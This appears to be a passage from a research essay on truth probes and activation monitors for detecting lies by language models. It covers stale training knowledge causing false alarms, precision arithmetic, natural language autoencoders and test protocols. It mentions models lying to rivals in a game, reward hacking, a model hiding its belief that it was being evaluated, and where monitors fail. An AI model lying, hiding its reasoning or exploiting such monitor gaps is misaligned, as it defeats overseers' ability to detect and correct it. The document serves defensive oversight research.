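Jayabahu gives a general explanation for this kind of failure. In a game, the prompt tells a model a secret value, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and reverse for a rival. If a researcher trains a truth probe only on conversations with allies, the true value always matches the answer the game calls for. The training labels therefore don't determine which of the two the probe learns to track, even though they are opposites in conversations with rivals.

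In a Gemma 2 9B model that lied to every rival, a probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on rivals at the last layer, ranking nearly every case backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the activations still contained the true value. Someone who saw only the first result might wrongly conclude that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it. The second probe had about twice as many examples, including labelled ones from rivals, and the prompt stated the value outright, so the experiment doesn't show that the model held a belief about it.

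The same ambiguity affects a truth probe trained only on prompts without documents. For those prompts, "true according to the model's memory" and "true according to everything the model has read" give the same labels. The labels differ when a report contradicts the memory, and the training data doesn't determine which one the probe's score will follow. Researchers could influence this by adding examples in which a correct report overrides an outdated memory. Jayabahu points out that labelled lies may be unavailable for a model that nobody has caught lying. Honest answers about new documents are easier to obtain, because a developer can collect and check them without first catching the model in a lie.

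Jayabahu also derives an identity that applies directly to changed facts. Reversing every label turns an AUROC of $a$ into $1-a$. In a test made up entirely of stale claims and of newly true claims that were false at the cutoff, the current labels are the reverse of the cutoff labels, so

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{current}} = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{cutoff}}$$

On facts that changed after training, a probe that followed the training text perfectly would score 1.0 by the old labels and 0 by the new ones. An honest but outdated model should therefore produce a score far below chance on current labels, so such a score isn't evidence of concealment.

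### How many alarms would be real?

Even a small group of honest statements can swamp a monitor with false alarms if the monitor handles that group badly. Suppose a model makes 10,000 assertions. Ten are lies, 300 are honest statements of newly retrieved facts, and 9,690 are other honest statements. The monitor catches 90% of the lies and wrongly flags 1% of the ordinary honest statements, but it flags 40% of the retrieved facts because they contradict the model's memory. All of these rates are invented. The expected alarms are

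$$\underbrace{10 \times 0.90}_{9\ \text{lies}} + \underbrace{9{,}690 \times 0.01}_{96.9} + \underbrace{300 \times 0.40}_{120} = 225.9$$

Only 9 of about 226 alarms are lies, a precision of 4%. The retrieved facts make up 3% of the assertions but cause 53% of the alarms. The result depends on how often the monitor flags them:

| False alarm rate on retrieved facts | Expected alarms | Share that are lies |
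|---|---|---|
| 1%, as for other statements | 109 | 8.3% |
| 10% | 136 | 6.6% |
| 40% | 226 | 4.0% |
| 90% | 376 | 2.4% |

Precision is low even in the first row because lies are rare. But at the 40% rate, a reviewer has to read 25 alarms to find one lie, instead of 12. Precision would fall further over time as more of the model's answers rely on news from after the cutoff. With 1,000 retrieved facts among the 10,000 assertions, it would fall to 1.8%.

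An average can hide all this, because the false alarm rate across the 9,990 honest statements is still only 2.2%, which might look acceptable in a summary of the monitor's performance.

Switching the monitor off for answers based on documents would remove the 120 false alarms, but the monitor would then miss every lie about a document. If three of the ten lies were about documents, it would catch 6.3 lies on average instead of 9, and precision would rise only to about 6%.

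### What companies run now

Anthropic already runs production monitors built on tools that translate its models' internal activity into text, according to *Interpretability team priorities update*, a post by Jack Lindsey of the company's interpretability team (3 December 2026). The team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

According to the post, the company wants them because monitoring a model by reading its output and written reasoning could become less effective as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning.

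A natural language autoencoder is one way to turn an activation into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy turns an activation $h$ into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone:

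$$h \;\rightarrow\; \text{description} \;\rightarrow\; \hat h$$

Training rewards the pair for making $\hat h$ close to $h$. It doesn't reward faithful or readable descriptions, but the researchers found that the descriptions became more informative over training. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method uncovered cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so, and the team corroborated these findings with other methods.

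Descriptions like these might help with changed facts because, unlike a truth score, which is a single number, they could include both the office-holder named in a report and the one the model learned in training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't report testing this, and a fluent description could also be wrong.

Other work on internal monitors focuses on particular kinds of misbehaviour. *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes activation probes that the company built to detect reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating on its task. These probes don't test whether claims are true, so outdated beliefs are less of a concern for them. But there is little experience with any of these tools. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that many monitoring techniques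 are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

### Tests before and after an update

A monitor's test set should include changed facts, each labelled for whether it was true at the training cutoff and whether it was true on the judgement date. The test should cover all four cases from the table above and report a separate alarm rate for each, since an overall rate can hide a failure on retrieved facts. A few hundred honest answers based on new documents would be enough for a useful estimate of the false alarm rate. If the monitor wrongly flags 40% of such answers, a sample of 300 would usually give a measured rate between about 34% and 46%. Ten lies would give only a rough estimate of the share of lies the monitor catches. These tests are recommended because labels go out of date and probes fail in unfamiliar contexts. No study has compared monitors developed with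 and without them.

An explicit date makes it clear whether a statement should be labeled true or false, but it helps less with the statement's probe score. If a monitor adds a date to something the model has said, it scores a sentence the model didn't write, and the new wording alone could shift the score. It is probably safer to leave the assertion unchanged and record three dates next to its score: the training cutoff, the date of any document, and the date of the assertion.

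Developers need to retest the monitor whenever they update the model. Fine-tuning can make truth harder to separate from falsehood, and an implanted false claim can score as true. An old probe and a newly trained one can also disagree. In one of Jayabahu's comparisons, both classified every ally conversation correctly, but on the same rival conversations the retrained probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the old one 0.986. On a task where the model had to work out the secret value, the old probe fell to 0.282 while retrained probes reached 1.000. Developers should therefore run both probes after an update and investigate any large difference before deciding that the model has changed.

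A monitor that passes these tests may still fail during a conversation. Lampinen and colleagues saw truth scores reverse during role-play, and they warn that a score in the "factual" range doesn't guarantee reliability.

### Checks while the model is in use

To find out whether a low truth score comes from a new document, a monitor can score the same assertion twice, with the document in the prompt and without it. Suppose that the truth probe follows documents at least in part. The two scores would then suggest the following:

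| Score without the document | Score with the document | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | High | The model is reporting something new from the document |
| Low | Low | The assertion conflicts with both sources and may be a lie |
| High | High | Memory and document agree |
| High | Low | The model is repeating its memory against the document |

An answer naming Starmer should fall in the first row and wouldn't need an alarm. The evidence for this method is indirect. Schouten and colleagues found that even random letters can move a truth score, so the monitor should repeat the comparison with an unrelated document of the same length, for a total of three model runs per assertion. A conflict probe might provide similar information with less computation. Neither method can establish whether the document is true, so an honest repetition of an invented report also falls in the first row.

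None of the three tools flags an honest but outdated answer, so catching one requires an external check. A drift probe could help decide which answers to check first.

A model given newer information can't be relied on to notice that a fact has changed. In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested whether assistants notice when a user's later statement makes an earlier one obsolete. In one example, a user who cycles to work every day later mentions a broken leg. For each of 400 scenarios, the team asked whether the old fact still held, asked a question that wrongly assumed it did, and made a request that depended on the new situation, such as planning the week's commute. The best system they evaluated handled 55.2% of these correctly. Models often retrieved the newer statement but didn't act on it. The facts concerned users' lives rather than public offices, and newer models may do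 better, but the result suggests that an assistant can give an outdated answer even when the correction is in its prompt.

External checks would also reduce false alarms. In the worked example, suppose a perfect fact-checker reviews all 226 alarms and drops those about accurate statements. If every retrieved fact is accurate, the 120 alarms about retrieved facts disappear. If 95% of the other honest statements are accurate too, about 5 of their 97 alarms remain. As long as all nine lies are false, 9 of the 14 remaining alarms are real, which raises precision from 4% to about 65%.

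The fact-checker would also drop any lie that happened to match the current facts, although such a lie is as much a sign of dishonesty as any other. A reviewer who wants to know whether the model can be trusted, and not only whether its answers are right, should keep a sample of the accurate statements that the monitor flagged and ask the model about the same facts in neutral prompts. If its neutral answers differ from what it asserted, and no document explains the difference, the assertion may have been a lie.
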